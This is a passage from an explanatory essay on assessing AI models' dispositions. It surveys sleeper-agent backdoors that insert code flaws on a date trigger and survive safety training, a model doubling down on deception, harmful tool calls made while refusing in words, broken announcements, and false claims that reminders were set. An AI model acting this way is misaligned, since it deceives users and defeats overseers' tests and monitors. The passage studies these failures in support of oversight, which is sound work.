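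Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built models of this kind in 2024 and called them sleeper agents. In one experiment, the model wrote secure code when the year in its instructions was 2023 and inserted security flaws when it was 2024. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that such behaviour could survive standard safety training, including adversarial training meant to remove it. In some cases, adversarial training made the models better at recognising their triggers, so they hid the behaviour and looked safe.

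This can work without a plan stored in the conversation. The weights contain the rule and the date triggers it, much as the imaginary first-message network turned a letter count into a fruit. A tester could copy a 2023 conversation a thousand times, ask each copy for a different program and get secure code every time. The flaws would appear only in a branch that changed the date. The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues would probably miss them too, because a test set without the trigger contains no evidence that risk jumps suddenly when the trigger appears.

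Hubinger's team trained the trigger into their models deliberately, so their experiment doesn't show that ordinary training creates sleeper agents. Such models may also be detectable. In follow-up work that year, researchers at Anthropic found that simple probes of the activations could predict almost perfectly when these models would misbehave, though an implanted behaviour may be easier to detect than one that arose by itself.

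A model can also use visible text to keep up a deception. The survey quotes a finding by Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, that an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes doubled down on a deception when asked about it. The model could read its earlier messages, so it didn't need a hidden plan to stay consistent with them.

Part of the reassurance is justified. A chatbot without notes can carry a plan from one turn to the next only through the text and its weights, so a monitor who reads the whole context sees everything that distinguishes this conversation from others. But the monitor may not know how the weights will determine the chatbot's response to that context.

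### Asking models what they would do

The easiest way to learn about a model's dispositions would be to ask it. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how well this works in *Strangers to Themselves*, using twelve models and nine sets of behaviour. For example, they measured how often a model abandons a correct answer in each subject area when a user objects, and asked the model to predict those rates. They scored the predictions by their correlation with actual behaviour, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

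| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same questions, asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

The best of these predictions came from a method that did not query the model. Models also estimated rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Leading commercial models were no more accurate about their own tendencies than smaller ones.

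Other models' behaviour is a good guide to a particular model's behaviour only where models behave alike. On tests of whether agents follow a company's policies, nearly all of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the individual model, and the correlation with other models' behaviour was −0.09. Models shown the opening of those tests predicted behaviour only slightly better, with a correlation of 0.11. A firm that wants to know whether its agent will follow the refund policy therefore has to test that agent.

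Sincere-sounding promises to obey a rule don't help much either. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), three models professed strong or absolute commitment to their rules in every run, but then broke them under pressure in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs, depending on the model. Because the models gave this assurance in every run, it couldn't be used to predict which runs would break the rules.

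A model's words can also conflict with what it is doing at that moment. *Lumen-bench* (2026) examined 16,822 cases in which a model responded to a test with a substantive call to a software tool. In 8.57% of them, the model took a harmful action while refusing or objecting in words. Llama 4 Scout did this in 137 of 272 cases. Someone who read only the text could record these cases as refusals.

Measured behaviour is also a limited guide, because a model's dispositions may be quite narrow. In the games that Shi and colleagues ran, Claude Opus 4.6 never broke an announcement when the group's reward depended on its laziest member, but did so 61.9% of the time when the group needed a volunteer. Its behaviour also changed with experience. In the restaurant game, it broke every announcement in the first round but only 6% in the second. Calling the model honest or dishonest would therefore predict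 little. A description such as "usually keeps its word in this game after the opening round" would be useful to somebody planning to use it there.

### Promises made in public

We can also ignore what happens inside a chatbot and hold it, or the company running it, to what it has said. The philosopher Charles Hamblin treated a speaker's commitments in a dialogue as a running record of what the speaker has stated or accepted, whether or not the speaker believes it. Robert Brandom similarly held that asserting something means taking responsibility for it, so others may ask for reasons and object to contradictions. In this sense, a chatbot that says "Ready" has committed to answering about one object. If its answers contradict one another, it has broken that commitment, even if it never chose an object.

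*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar approach to promises. It defines a commitment as an action that a debtor owes a creditor under a stated condition and within a certain time, unless something releases the debtor. A chatbot that says "I'll remind you tomorrow" owes the user a reminder. If it has no scheduler and runs only when the user writes, the promise is empty from the start. An inspector can establish this from one reply and the system's configuration, without waiting until tomorrow.

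Four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters were given 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and similar tasks. When the models had no tools and no information about their own limits, 45.9% of their replies contained an empty promise or a false claim that something was done. The figure for the commercial model GPT-6.1 Sol was 4.4%, although it judged its own replies. Every model sometimes promised to act and then didn't call the right tool, even though it was available. Telling the smaller models the system's limits nearly halved their failures when they had no way to do what the user asked, but made no difference when they had a scheduler.

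"I've thought of an object" looks a lot like a claim that a reminder has been set when no reminder exists. But checking a chatbot's configuration works well for promises about actions and less well for claims about what a model has in mind. A chatbot can't send tomorrow's reminder without a scheduler, whereas the constant-object network could keep to one object after saying "Ready" without any tools.

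Promises also involve other people's rights, which dispositions don't. According to *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026), only someone with the proper standing, such as the person who received the promise, should be able to cancel it. In simulated workplace chats, smaller models kept promises after that person had released them, while larger models and those that reasoned first dropped promises when anyone directly told them to. Nearly all the models resumed a promise when a bystander told them to. A model that never gives up a promise has a steady disposition, but it is wrong about when the obligation ends.

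It isn't always clear that a statement was a promise. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, found that nine models departed from their announced actions in 56.6% of cases, but the researchers had written and assigned those announcements. That measures whether a model follows an announcement it didn't write, and someone could reasonably deny that such an announcement binds it. In *When Agents Lie*, the agents wrote their own announcements, but the rules made these non-binding. Llama 4 Maverick's agents announced that they would order the expensive meal and then nearly always ordered the cheap one, which left the whole group better off. The paper also found that some models treated announcements as binding and others didn't, and that mixed groups had lasting gaps in payoffs as a result.

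### The case for written commitments

Some people would prioritize stored commitments over everything else because they are the easiest to check. Measuring a disposition can take thousands of samples, and reading activations requires access and tools that few outsiders have. But anyone with permission can read a stored note before the agent acts. In the games where agents broke their announcements most often, they had already written more than 90% of the breaches into their private plans. A monitor comparing plans with announcements could have warned the other players.

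Written records can also improve behaviour. Tang and colleagues ran their checker on each reply and had the flagged replies rewritten. This removed more failures than instructing the models to call the right tool or say no, and it caused fewer needless refusals. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* reports that an agent can keep its own ledger of promises and, once told the rule about who may cancel them, can track what it owes without an outside source. The notebook helped in a similar way in Hangman.

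This is a good argument for requiring agents to keep records, but it doesn't show that the records are complete. A sleeper agent doesn't need to write anything down before the trigger appears. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, a judge model read the reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements, and for most of the nine models, the reasoning usually showed no awareness of breaking a promise. Searching that reasoning for mentions of lying would have missed most of the broken announcements, but comparing each announcement with the action would have caught them all.

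So an incriminating note is much stronger evidence of a problem than a clean note is of safety. Testers can find out how far to trust an agent's notes by editing them, as with the hidden note in the game. If the agent's later behaviour doesn't change to match, something else is guiding that behaviour, and the monitor needs to look beyond the notes.
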